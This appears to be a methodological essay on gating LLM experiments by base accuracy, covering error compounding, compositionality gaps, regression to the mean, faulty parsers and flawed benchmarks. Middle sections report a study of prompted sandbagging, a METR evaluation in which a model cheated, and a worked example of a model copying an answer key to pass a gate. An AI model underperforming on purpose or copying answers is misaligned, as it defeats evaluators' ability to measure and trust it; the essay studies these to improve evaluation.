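Instead of running a pilot, a researcher might judge from experience which tasks a model can do. In the single-author preprint *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) recorded predictions before running any models. They concerned how accurately six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters would do 12 simple word tasks when their internal states were altered. For each task, Nadaf averaged a model's internal values over prompts that contained worked examples, subtracted the average for prompts without them, and added the difference to the model's internal state while it processed a bare question.

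Results on all 12 tasks were above the range Nadaf predicted. Nadaf expected 0 to 5% for capitalizing a word, and the average over the six models was 47.3%. For naming a word's first letter, the prediction was 5 to 20% and the result was 63.2%. For plurals, the prediction was 30 to 50% and the result was 95.8%. Nadaf tried many strengths and layers and kept the best result, which pushes scores up and may explain part of the gap.

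Ordinary accuracy would have been just as hard to predict. The base version of Llama-3.1 8B capitalized 7% of the words correctly when it saw only the question and 86% when the prompt included five examples. With the same examples, both Gemma models scored 100% and both Mistral models scored 8%. Because accuracy varies this much with the prompt and between models of similar size, a pilot has to use the exact model and prompt that the main run will use.

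### Gates in use

After the predictions failed, Nadaf kept the difficulty ratings but required a task to exceed an average accuracy of 10% on a given model before it could enter a further set of causal tests on that model. Although using one rule for every task prevents favouritism, Nadaf gives no reason for choosing 10%, and it is too low for some of the tasks it admitted. For example, reversing the sentiment of a phrase passed with 12.5% accuracy on the base version of Gemma-2. Nadaf then copied internal values from runs with the right added vector into runs with the wrong one. This restored no correct answers at any layer. Nadaf takes results like this as evidence that hard tasks have no localized computation to recover, but at such low accuracy there were few correct answers to recover.

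The 10% threshold also doesn't account for differences in the chance level. Naming an object's colour has only about eight possible answers, so a model that always named the most common colour would probably score above 10%. Nadaf handled this problem well in another part of the paper, which tested whether a small network could read the answer from a model's internal values. The network's ten best guesses for the colour included the right one 82% to 88% of the time. An identical network trained on shuffled answers did at least as well, at 88% to 99%, because ten guesses cover nearly all the colours. Nadaf counted a network as successful only if it reached 10% and beat the one trained on shuffled answers by at least 5 percentage points, and none did so for colours. A threshold based on a control like this is much more informative than a fixed 10%.

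Researchers can also be too quick to blame an awkward result on a model's failure to meet the accuracy threshold. On the base version of Llama, Nadaf found that the more similar two added vectors were, the worse one worked in place of the other for naming a word's category (a correlation of −0.51). Nadaf attributes this to a floor effect, since the model's accuracy on the task was 8.5%. The floor effect may not be the whole explanation, because the base version of Mistral showed almost the same correlation (−0.46) with an accuracy of 31.5%, well above the threshold.

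Ghosh and colleagues tested five models on six sets of questions and recorded whether the pilot accuracy of each of the 30 combinations was between 25% and 80%. They did not exclude any combination for low or high accuracy, though they note that some earlier studies had dropped those outside a chosen range. Their limits are a convention, since they don't derive them, but sensible. On questions where guessing almost never works, a 12.5-point drop from 25% would halve a model's accuracy, and a 10-point rise from 80% would halve its errors.

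Keeping every combination lets readers see whether a surprising result comes from a model that could hardly do the task. When five combinations of model and mathematics questions gave an unexpected result, Ghosh and colleagues ruled out a floor effect because accuracy ranged from 13% to 59%. However, 13% is well below their own lower limit, so the argument is weaker for that combination. They did exclude data when stated confidence varied too little. One hypothesis, which compared a base model with a version trained to follow instructions, required at least three different levels of stated confidence in each set of questions. The base model used essentially two of the five available labels, which left no usable data, so they reported that they couldn't test the hypothesis. Without the rule, the analysis might have returned a misleading rate of 0.0%.

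A gate can also measure behaviour when there are no right or wrong answers. *ALLOCBENCH* (Wang and Xu, 2026) tests whether models use a limited number of commitments sensibly. A model sees 60 items from eight classes, one at a time, and can commit to a class at most three times. Each commitment earns a point for the current item and every later item of that class, so it makes sense to wait until a class has appeared more than once. The main measure is the share of commitments made the first time a class appears. The items are coloured balls in the abstract version and mathematics problems in the others, where the model commits by claiming a problem, claiming it and supplying code, or building a working script.

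Wang and Xu wanted to know whether writing code makes models commit too early, a question that only makes sense for a model that waits in the abstract version. Their preregistered gate for two GPT models therefore required all 24 abstract sessions to finish, an average of at least 2.5 commitments per session, and no more than 50% of commitments at first sight. A fourth criterion compared the models' points with those of a statistical reference player, but it appears only in a footnote because both models met it easily. GPT-5.4-mini passed with 15% of its commitments at first sight and GPT-5.6 Sol with 24%.

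Wang and Xu set the smallest effect of interest at a 30-point rise, which was about half the gap in their pilot and about four standard errors with 24 sessions. The 50% limit left enough room for this effect, since a model at the limit could still rise by 50 points, although they don't give this as the reason for the limit. The minimum number of commitments is also useful, because a percentage based on a handful of commitments is mostly noise. GPT-5.4-mini made three commitments in every abstract session, but when it only had to claim mathematics problems, it made none in 17 of the 24 sessions. Its 29% at first sight in that version is based on about 17 commitments. The gate didn't catch this shortage because it covered only the abstract version.

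Even a well-founded threshold has to be applied as written. Under the preregistered rule, the problem begins at the first step between neighbouring versions where first-sight commitment rises by at least 30 points. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 0% when claiming problems, 39% when it also had to supply code, and 100% when it had to build scripts. The first qualifying step is therefore the one to supplying code, but Wang and Xu report the later step, to building scripts. Their reading is understandable, since at 39% the model was still waiting more often than not, but it departs from the rule they registered.

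*Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026), another single-author preprint, used two gates in sequence to check that models had followed an instruction. It gave three small models 2,000 questions with ten options each and told them either to answer honestly or to underperform on purpose, to test whether an underperforming model favours certain letters regardless of the options' content. To pass the first gate, a model told to underperform had to concentrate its answers on fewer letters, with a normalized entropy below 0.90. Normalized entropy is 1 if the model uses all ten letters equally and 0 if it uses only one. To pass the second gate, the model's accuracy had to drop by at least 5 points, with a paired test significant at the 1% level.

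Only Llama-3-8B met both the entropy and accuracy criteria. Its entropy was 0.681, and its accuracy fell from 38.0% to 21.7%. The other two models' accuracy fell by only 1.3 and 2.5 points. Requiring a minimum drop as well as statistical significance was a good decision, because with 2,000 paired questions a drop of less than 3 points can be significant. The entropy limit has some support from a pilot, in which Llama scored 0.977 when answering honestly and 0.793 when told to underperform. The 5-point minimum for the accuracy drop looks like a convention.

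In the main test, Cacioli shifted the options and required the model to keep the same letter on more than half of the questions, assuming that a model that chose by letter would do so nearly every time. The model kept the same letter on 37.3% of them, and Cacioli acknowledges that the threshold was badly calibrated. The pilot had used only one order of options, so it couldn't have shown what figure to expect.

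### What counts as correct

An accuracy threshold is meaningful only together with a scoring rule. Ghosh and colleagues had a human check 200 automatically graded answers and required at least 95% agreement. Overall agreement was 97.5%, so the grading passed. But all five disagreements came from the grader for symbolic mathematics, which had marked correct answers wrong because of their formatting. That grader scored about 50 of the 200 answers, so its own agreement was about 90%, below the required 95%.

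Ghosh and colleagues say that accuracy on reasoning questions is "slightly understated" as a result. If the sample is representative, the error is about 10 points wherever this grader was used, but with only 50 answers it could be from about 3 to 22 points. A model that really solved 75% of such questions might then score 65% and fail a 70% threshold. An audit should therefore set a separate minimum for each grader, and the researcher should fix the grader before comparing any model with the threshold.

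Cheating is harder to score, because the answer is correct but the model didn't do the task. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, faced this problem in June 2026 when it estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. The estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR counted the runs in which the model cheated, and METR did not consider these estimates robust.

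The same choice could decide whether a model passes a competence gate. Suppose the model in the arithmetic experiment can open files, and on 60 of the 200 gate items it finds the answer key and copies from it. On the other 140 items it works alone and gets 100 right. Its accuracy is 80% if copied answers count as correct, 50% if they count as wrong, and 71% if the researcher excludes those items. With a 70% gate, the model fails if copied answers count as wrong and passes otherwise, though only narrowly if they are excluded.

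Copied answers should count as wrong in a competence gate, because they give no evidence that the model can do the arithmetic. The resulting 50% may underestimate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those 60 chains without copying. The researcher can find out by removing the answer key and rerunning the gate on new items, if the plan allows it.

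## Establishing competence in multi-step reasoning

To pass a 70% gate on the arithmetic task, a model has to get at least 140 of 200 six-step chains right. A model that rarely gets an individual step wrong can still fail, because one mistake anywhere in a chain usually makes the final digit wrong.

### How errors compound

If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and the steps succeed or fail independently, it gets a *k*-step problem right with probability *p*ᵏ. With *p* = 0.95, it solves 73.5% of six-step problems and 69.8% of seven-step problems, so six-step problems meet a 70% accuracy threshold but seven-step problems don't.

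| Steps | 90% accuracy per step | 95% per step | 99% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| 3 | 72.9% | 85.7% | 97.0% |
| 6 | 53.1% | 73.5% | 94.1% |
| 7 | 47.8% | 69.8% | 93.2% |
| 12 | 28.2% | 54.0% | 88.6% |

Small differences in single-step accuracy become large differences in accuracy on long chains. A model with 95% accuracy per step stays above 70% accuracy on chains of up to six steps, compared with 35 steps for a model with 99% accuracy per step. To reach 70% on six-step chains, a model needs a single-step accuracy of at least 0.7^(1/6), or 94.2%.

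A researcher can't replace the test on whole chains with an estimate calculated from single-step accuracy. If a model gets 190 of 200 single steps right, its true accuracy per step could easily be anywhere from 92% to 98%, which corresponds to between 61% and 89% on six-step chains.

The researcher should measure *p* as the rate at which the model gets the last digit of a step right, because only the last digit affects the score in the arithmetic experiment. Working out 12 × 3 as 46, for example, does no harm. A wrong last digit stays wrong unless a later mistake happens to cancel it, because adding, subtracting, and multiplying by 3, 7 or 9 all turn different last digits into different last digits. If wrong digits are random, cancellation raises the accuracy on seven-step chains by about half a percentage point, from just below 70% to just above, so the cut-off between six and seven steps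 is only approximate.

The steps in real problems are rarely independent. Some chains are harder than others at every step, which raises whole-chain accuracy above *p*ᵏ. Suppose the model makes no mistakes on half of the chains and has 90% accuracy per step on the other half. Its average accuracy per step is 95%, but it solves 76.6% of six-step chains instead of 73.5%, and 64.1% of twelve-step chains instead of 54.0%.

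Models can also recover from a wrong step. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took correct solutions written by Gemma-2-9B, altered one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. On the GSM8K word problems, only 3.9% of the continuations ended in a wrong answer. In 94.5% the model reached the right answer without mentioning the error, and in 1.6% it pointed the error out. The model probably recovers less often from its own mistakes, because it tends to make them on problems that are hard for it, while Jia and Mu planted errors in solutions it had got right.

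Accuracy can also fall well below *p*ᵏ, because a model that can do every step may still be unable to combine them.

### Testing the steps and then the whole

A component check tests each step of a problem as a separate question and then tests the whole problem. If the problem is to start at 7, add 5, multiply by 3 and subtract 8, the separate questions are 7 + 5, 12 × 3 and 36 − 8. Each question supplies the correct starting number, so a mistake in one step can't affect the next. The separate questions and the whole problem should use the same answer format and settings.

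Suppose the model gets 95% of single steps right. If it gets about 73% of six-step chains right, mistakes in individual steps are enough to explain its failures. If it gets only 40% right, it is probably failing at something the single steps don't test, such as keeping track of the running total. In that case, shortening the chain may help more than using easier sums.

Language models often fail in this way on questions that combine two facts. To name the capital of the country where a landmark stands, a model needs to know the country and that country's capital. Press and colleagues tested the GPT-3 models on two-fact questions and named the shortfall the compositionality gap. It measures how often a model answers both single-fact questions correctly but gets the combined question wrong. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, plot it as

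gap = 1 − (questions with both parts and the whole correct) / (questions with both parts correct).

The size of the gap depends on the denominator. If a model knows both parts of 40 questions out of 100 and combines them correctly in 30 of those 40, this formula gives a gap of 25%, because it divides the 10 failures by 40. Dividing by all 100 questions would give 10%.

Khandelwal and Pavlick tested models on four tasks with 100 examples each. The gap fell from 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% for the largest, but did not improve between 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. GPT-4o had a gap of 49%. Models that could write up to 2,000 tokens of reasoning before answering had smaller gaps. The gap was 18% for o4-mini and 31% for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-V3, which is from the same generation as R1 but did not reason before answering, had a gap of 41%. Newer models have since overtaken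 all of these, so researchers need to measure the gap again on the model they use in their experiment.

Khandelwal and Pavlick tested a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 18 tasks, such as finding a word's opposite and then translating it, or adding 100 to a number and then doubling the result. Depending on the task, the model failed on 20% to 100% of the examples for which it could do every part. Across tasks, the share of examples where it could do all the parts did not correlate with the share where it also got the whole right. In the main runs, the model had to infer the task from ten input-output pairs, so some failures may have come from inferring the wrong task rather than from failing to combine the parts.

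A correct answer to the combined question doesn't prove that the model went through the steps either. Khandelwal and Pavlick tried to read the intermediate answer from the internal values of the same Llama model. They could clearly see the opposite of a word when the model had to find that opposite and translate it into Spanish. But when the model had to give the birth year of a film's director, they found no sign of the director at all, even on questions the model got right. The method may have missed the director, or the model may have linked the film to the year directly.

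*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026), a single-author preprint, used a check on individual facts as a screening step. It tested three small models, with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, on 20 two-fact chains, such as Eiffel Tower to France to Paris. The models knew nearly all the individual facts but could combine only about half the pairs.

| Model | First fact | Second fact | Combined question | Combined question, reworded | Chains kept |
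|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 11 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 11 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 10 |

With only 20 chains, these scores are imprecise. A score of 12 is consistent with a true accuracy of about 39% to 78%, but not with the 95% or more expected from single-fact accuracy if the steps were independent.

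The models typically went wrong by stopping halfway. For example, a model asked for the capital of Hamlet's country might answer "Denmark". Yavuz tried to cause this error by copying the values of 12 neurons from a run on the first single-fact question into a run on the combined question. This worked in 9 of 11 chains for Qwen, 9 of 11 for Llama and 8 of 10 for Gemma. In chains where the model already made the error, the intervention would have seemed to work even if it had no effect. Yavuz therefore kept a chain only if the model answered both single-fact questions and the first wording of the combined question correctly, and scored the right answer above the intermediate one by a set margin.

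### Why knowing both facts is not enough

Two studies from 2026 suggest that the problem comes from how models learn facts. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model from scratch on invented symbolic facts and on examples that combined some of them. The model learned all the single facts, and it could combine facts in new ways if the fact needed for the second step had already been used as a second step in training. If it had seen that fact only on its own, accuracy on the combined question stayed near chance even after much longer training.

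Their explanation relies on the fact that a model's layers run one after another. When the model answers a single-fact question, the early layers look up the fact and the later layers only turn it into an output. In a two-step question, the early layers find the intermediate answer, and the later layers then have to look up the second fact, which they have not learned to do. Zhang and colleagues tested this by building a model that runs its input through the same layers twice. That model could combine the facts that the ordinary one could not, which supports the explanation.

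Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, found a similar pattern with ordinary English text. They trained GPT-2-style models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, then asked them questions such as when a person's friend was born. One model answered 97% of single-fact questions correctly but only about 1% of two-fact questions. If errors on the two steps had been independent, it would have answered 94% of the two-fact questions correctly.

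Adding two-fact text about some of the people to the training data raised accuracy on new two-fact questions about those people to as much as 76%. Accuracy stayed at 1% or 2% on two-fact questions about everyone else and on three-fact questions about anyone. Testing those models only on two-fact questions would therefore have badly overestimated their accuracy on three-fact questions. The models were small (the largest had 774 million parameters) and couldn't write out any steps, so the study is better evidence that such failures can happen than of how common they are in large models.

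Larger models can also fail in this way, though this depends heavily on the set-up. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, trained four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, on invented facts about who was married to whom and where each spouse was born. The models recalled the single facts perfectly, and could usually name the birthplace of someone's spouse if they wrote out the steps. When they had to answer without writing out the steps, their accuracy was at chance. Two attempts to fix this by changing how Llama 3 8B learned the facts also failed.

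Despite this result, Balesni and colleagues found that a model could sometimes combine two facts without writing out its reasoning when only one of them was invented. Llama 3 8B learned, for example, that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, and had to say who created that language. It answered about 20% of such questions correctly. It knew over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, so it would have scored about 64% if the two steps had succeeded independently. It also did better than chance when both facts were invented but appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. When a model passes every component check but fails the whole task, teaching it the same facts in a different way may therefore give a different result.

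A model can also answer a multi-step question correctly without working through the steps. It might name the wife of the singer of "Imagine" because the song and Yoko Ono often appear in the same documents, without identifying John Lennon first. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) describes a set of questions that excludes any whose starting point and answer occur together in several large collections of training text. It also excludes comparison questions with only two possible answers, because a model can easily guess those. On the remaining questions, models combined facts poorly without written steps and well with them, though results varied greatly between types of question. The filter is approximate because researchers usually can't search the data a model was trained on.

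New random chains, like those in the arithmetic experiment, largely avoid the problem of memorized answers. They also supply all the numbers in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to recall them, but it may still be unable to combine them. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), Allen-Zhu gave models a few short sentences with three people's birth years, followed by three sentences each saying that someone else was born in the same year as one of them. On a question that required combining two of these sentences, most models with up to 8 billion parameters scored close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. Ordinary transformers, the design behind most language models, reached about 50% at the largest size, but this advantage mostly disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of unrelated text. None of these models had been trained beyond their initial training to follow instructions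 or reason.

Allen-Zhu also ran a one-step test, which asked for a birth year stated in the prompt. Models with an alternative "linear" design were unreliable at this when the prompt included 500 tokens of background. If one of them fails a two-step question in a prompt of that length, it may not have found the first fact.

### Two limits for studies of written reasoning

Some studies test whether the steps a model writes determine its answer. A researcher might change one written step in an arithmetic chain and check whether the final digit changes accordingly. For this kind of study, the model needs to have high accuracy when it writes out its steps and do clearly worse when it doesn't. If it can get the answer without writing anything, the written steps may have no effect.

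Suppose a model's accuracy is *a* with written working and *w* without it, and that it can solve with working every problem it can solve without. Then *w*/*a* is the share of its correct written solutions for which it didn't need the working. If it scores 85% with working and 15% without, this share is 18%. If it scores 75% without, the share is 88%, and changing a written step will probably have little effect whatever the model is like. A plan might therefore require at least 70% with working and at most 25% without. Qwen-7B would pass on GSM8K but not on the school science questions, where it did just as well without working.

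The limit on accuracy without working would be circular in the original arithmetic experiment, because that experiment measures how much accuracy drops without working. The limit is appropriate only when the researcher assumes the drop occurs and is studying something else.

Jia and Mu's results show why task difficulty matters. They repeated their test of altered steps on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

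| Questions | Gemma's accuracy | Wrong answers after an altered step |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 40.9% |

In this comparison, the kind of alteration varied with the task set, because Jia and Mu altered numbers and operations on GSM8K and arguments on the other two sets. They therefore ran the missing combinations. Altered arguments led to wrong answers in 6.5% of cases on GSM8K, while altered numbers did so in 64.5% of cases on the multi-step arithmetic in BIG-Bench Hard. Difficulty evidently mattered much more than the kind of alteration. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model trained specifically to reason, was less affected by altered steps in general.

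Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, reached a similar conclusion without altering the models' solutions. They restarted the models 50 times from each point in these solutions and recorded how often the models reached the same final answer. On problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, nearly every solution contained at least one step that changed this rate substantially. In one geometry problem, a step that led the model to discover a sign error raised the rate from about 52% to 94%. Solutions to GSM8K problems were less likely to contain such a step.

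A task can also become too easy when the model improves. Du and colleagues found that with Qwen3-1.7B's thinking mode on, 61% of responses had an above 50% chance of ending correctly at every step, compared with 24% with the mode off. A researcher who moves to a stronger model must therefore check again that the task is neither too easy nor too hard.

Jia and Mu's description of the written steps on easy tasks as "decorative" is too strong for GSM8K. Their model could keep writing after the altered step, so it could redo the calculation. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, also altered a step and deleted the rest, but then immediately measured how strongly the model favoured the right answer. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B lost more than 96% of its margin in favour of that answer, though some of this loss may come from the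 deleted steps rather than the altered one. Jia and Mu had tested the same model and found that, as with Gemma, altered steps did less damage on easier tasks. Together, the two studies suggest that a model can depend on writing out its working without depending on any particular line of it, so the two limits can establish only that writing helps.

Ye and colleagues also found that Gemma-2-9B scored 99% on PrOntoQA, a set of multi-step logic problems, yet altering its written steps made it favour the right answer more strongly. A check based only on accuracy with written reasoning would miss this, and the model would pass easily.

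### Keeping only the items answered correctly

Many studies of written reasoning keep only the items that the model answered correctly. Jia and Mu kept the 7,691 of 11,390 questions that Gemma had answered correctly in at least three steps. Ye and colleagues also used only solutions with the right final answer. This makes sense, because altering a step can't spoil an answer that was already wrong. But if researchers select items after one attempt, some will be lucky successes, and accuracy will fall on the next attempt even if no step is altered.

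Suppose a model has a 0.9 chance of solving each of 500 items and a 0.3 chance of solving each of another 500. On a first run, it gets 450 of the easier items and 150 of the harder ones right. The researcher keeps only these 600, so accuracy on them starts at 100%. On a second run with nothing changed, the model would get, on average, 405 of the 450 and 45 of the 150 right, or 75% of the 600. If the second run had included an experimental change, the researcher might have blamed that change for the 25-point drop.

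This is regression to the mean, the tendency of items chosen for an extreme score to score closer to their average the next time. In general, the expected accuracy on the second run is the average of *p*² divided by the average of *p*, where *p* is now the chance of solving a given item. Here that is 0.45/0.60, or 75%. Regression to the mean also raises low scores. If the researcher kept the 400 items that the model got wrong, to see whether a new prompt would help, the model would get 37.5% of them right the second time even with the old prompt.

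One remedy is to screen each item several times and keep only those that the model gets right every time.

| Correct answers required | Items kept out of 1,000 | Harder items among those kept | Expected accuracy on the next run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 600 | 25% | 75% |
| 2 of 2 | 450 | 10% | 84% |
| 3 of 3 | 378 | 4% | 88% |
| 5 of 5 | 296 | under 1% | 90% |

Repeated screening removes most of the lucky successes, but it discards many items, and accuracy on the next run still doesn't reach 100%. The researcher therefore also needs to rerun the kept items without the experimental change and use that score as the baseline. If the model scores 75% on this control run and 40% with the change, the effect is 35 points, not the 60 that a 100% baseline would give.

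At temperature 0, an exact repeat usually gives the same answer, so it would hide the problem. In that case, the 0.9 and 0.3 in the example describe how often the model solves an item across small variations in the prompt. Almost any experimental change also alters the prompt, so the model may fail a borderline item that it solved before. The control should therefore include a harmless change, such as different wording with the same meaning. In an experiment that alters written steps, the researcher can paraphrase a step, as Ye and colleagues did for their controls.

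The bias is likely to be worse on hard tasks, where more of the correct answers are lucky. It could explain part of the rise in wrong answers that Jia and Mu found between GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, because words from the altered step reappeared more often in continuations that went wrong than in those that ignored the alteration. A researcher could estimate how much it explains by comparing continuations after the altered step with continuations after a harmless rewording. The arithmetic plan avoids the bias by keeping all 500 items in both conditions.

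Researchers who filter items should report how many they lost at each stage and why. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026), a single-author preprint on planning, does this well. In the study, a model chose between two routes towards different rewards in small invented worlds. Sion tested whether the model's internal state just before its choice contained information about the route it didn't take. A model first had to choose correctly in at least 70% of the simpler worlds. Qwen3-4B failed with 9 out of 16, and two models with about 32 billion parameters failed with 61% and 55%. Gemma-4-31B passed with 40 out of 40.

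The main test began with 4,800 worlds and ended with 293 pairs.

| Stage | Remaining |
|---|---|
| Worlds generated | 4,800 |
| After removing 1,000 wrong choices and 9 ties | 3,791 |
| After removing 359 worlds that the analysis couldn't handle | 3,432 |
| Pairs of deeper worlds that tested the main hypothesis | 293 pairs |

Most of the final reduction was unrelated to the model's ability. The hypothesis concerned only pairs of worlds with four-step routes in which the route not taken had changed. The design seems to allow at most 400 of these pairs, two for each of 200 families of related worlds, so wrong choices and ties removed about 107 pairs, or 27%. Sion had also registered a minimum of 180 pairs from 100 families and would have treated a result below it as insufficient. Without such a minimum, a researcher could lose most of the sample to filtering and still present the remainder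 as a full test.

The kept worlds probably include some lucky guesses. In an earlier check on four-step worlds, Gemma chose correctly in 48 of 60. With two routes to choose from, a model that knew the answer in 36 worlds and guessed in the other 24 would get the same score on average, and a quarter of its correct choices would be guesses. Requiring a correct choice in both worlds of a pair removes some lucky guesses but not all. Sion acknowledges that the findings apply only to worlds where the model chose correctly.

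## Deciding what to do when base accuracy is too low

Suppose the model in the arithmetic experiment gets only 54 of the 200 gate items right (27%) when it needs 140. It may be bad at six-step chains, but the test may also be faulty. The researcher should check for faults in the test first, because fixing them doesn't change the research question. Adding more items is the only other remedy that keeps the question the same, and it rarely helps enough.

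### Looking for faults in the test

The quickest check is to read some of the model's answers in full. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, a preprint on whether models use the reasoning they write, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) had Claude Opus sort news stories into four topics, including "world". The parser that extracted the model's answers from its text searched for "world" before the other topics and often found it in a passing remark. Measured accuracy was 27%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. It rose to 86% after they corrected the parser to look at the last three lines first.

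The faulty parser had also reversed one of their findings. They removed one written step at a time and counted how often the answer changed. With the old parser, the answer appeared to change 73% of the time, so the steps seemed essential. With the new parser, it changed 3.5% of the time. The old parser would produce the 73% figure if it misread 73% of the full responses but read the answers correctly once a step was removed, because each misreading would count as a changed answer.

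A score far below chance also suggests a fault. In the same preprint, the model Kimi-K2.5 labelled reviews as positive or negative with 79% accuracy when it wrote out its reasoning, but with 3% accuracy when it had to answer in one word. Guessing would get about half of these right, so the parser probably found no answer to read. Basu and Chakraborty concluded instead that Kimi can't do the task without reasoning, after three versions of the one-word instruction each scored 0%. Trying three wordings can't rule out a cause that all three share, such as a token limit that cuts off the reply.

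Cut-off replies can bring accuracy down to almost nothing. In *What Does a Harness Repair?*, Qwen3-14B had 512 tokens for its reasoning and answer together on a set of questions about ageing, and only 0.1% of its replies contained a readable answer. With reasoning switched off and a limit of 1,500 tokens, accuracy rose by 20 points, all of it from replies that had become readable. The study splits such a gain into three parts:

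Δ = Δ_V + Δ_B + Δ_L

Here Δ_V is the correct answers on items readable only in the new setting, Δ_B is the change in correct answers on items readable in both settings, and Δ_L is the loss of correct answers on items readable only in the old setting, each as a share of all items. For SmolLM3-3B on the GSM8K word problems, these were +19.7, −3.6 and −5.3 points, for a total gain of 10.8 points. The new setting made many more answers readable, but the model did slightly worse on items readable in both.

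Even after this change, Qwen3-14B scored only 20.3% on the ageing questions, while always giving the most common correct answer would have scored 53.9%. An automated search for better prompts raised the model's accuracy to about 54%. That would pass a gate set at 50%, but the model was now answering "Yes" to at least 94% of the mortality questions. After any repair, the researcher should compare the new score with the score from always giving the most common correct answer, and check how often the model gives each answer.

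Unclear instructions and wrong answer keys are harder to spot, because the model's replies look normal. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit for such flaws in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems in which a model reads a bug description, changes the code, and must pass tests that it can't see. OpenAI took the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs and had at least six engineers review each one. At least 59.4% of the 138 had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible. In 35.5% of the 138, a correct solution could fail the tests because it lacked an unnecessary detail, such as a function with a particular name that wasn't in the description. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. In one case, the original programmers had fixed three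 bugs at once and the description covered only one.

OpenAI chose these problems because models had failed them, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set. But the 82 flawed problems alone make up 16.4% of the set, so a model that solved every sound problem and none of the flawed ones would have scored at most 83.6%. The best reported score was 80.9%. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that were almost impossible to solve from the description, which suggests that it had seen the solutions, or information about them, in training. An audit of failures alone would miss problems like these, so a researcher should also audit a sample of the items the model got right. OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, but later found serious flaws in about 30% of its 731 public problems, according to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*.

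### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

A test can also contain items that nobody could solve. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested models on four puzzles at increasing levels of difficulty. In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of *n* disks between three pegs, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, *n* actors and their *n* agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is present. The models had 25 attempts at each level and up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. Beyond a certain level, which differed between models, accuracy fell to nearly zero and the models wrote less reasoning. Giving them the solution method for Tower of Hanoi didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues interpreted this as a sign of a fundamental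 limit in the models' reasoning.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argued that the test was at fault. River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, yet the scoring counted every attempt at those levels as a failure. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a later study of the same two puzzles, makes the same criticism. A simple program could have caught the error, because 12 people and a boat, each on one of two banks, have only 8,192 possible arrangements to search. Lawsen also pointed out that the prompt for another puzzle asked for the shortest solution, but the scoring accepted any valid one.

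Lawsen also objected that solutions to Tower of Hanoi become too long to write. At about 10 tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks (4,095 moves) but not for 13. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, nearly all the answers were correct. Lawsen concedes that there were too few trials for firm conclusions.

The River Crossing error is real, but it doesn't explain the collapse, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet already failed with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. The token limit doesn't explain it either, because most models failed before nine disks, which take 511 moves or roughly 5,000 tokens. The first version of Lawsen's comment put the limit at six or seven disks because it assumed that models wrote out the full list of moves at every step. Lawsen corrected this after readers objected. The revised version suggests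 that models choose to stop early, and cites a replication in which a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". That may account for some failures, but with 10 disks, Claude typically made its first error after about 100 correct moves, which looks more like a mistake than a decision to stop.

Asking for a program tests whether a model knows the method, while asking it to list 32,767 moves also tests whether it can carry out the method without a single error. A model that gets 99% of moves right would complete the 255 moves for eight disks only about 8% of the time, and it would need 99.86% accuracy per move to complete them 70% of the time. A model that knows the method but makes occasional errors could therefore score near zero. Without the unsolvable levels, the results still show that these models, from early 2025, couldn't reliably carry out long procedures in writing,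 but they are much weaker evidence of a fundamental limit on reasoning.

### Choosing a remedy

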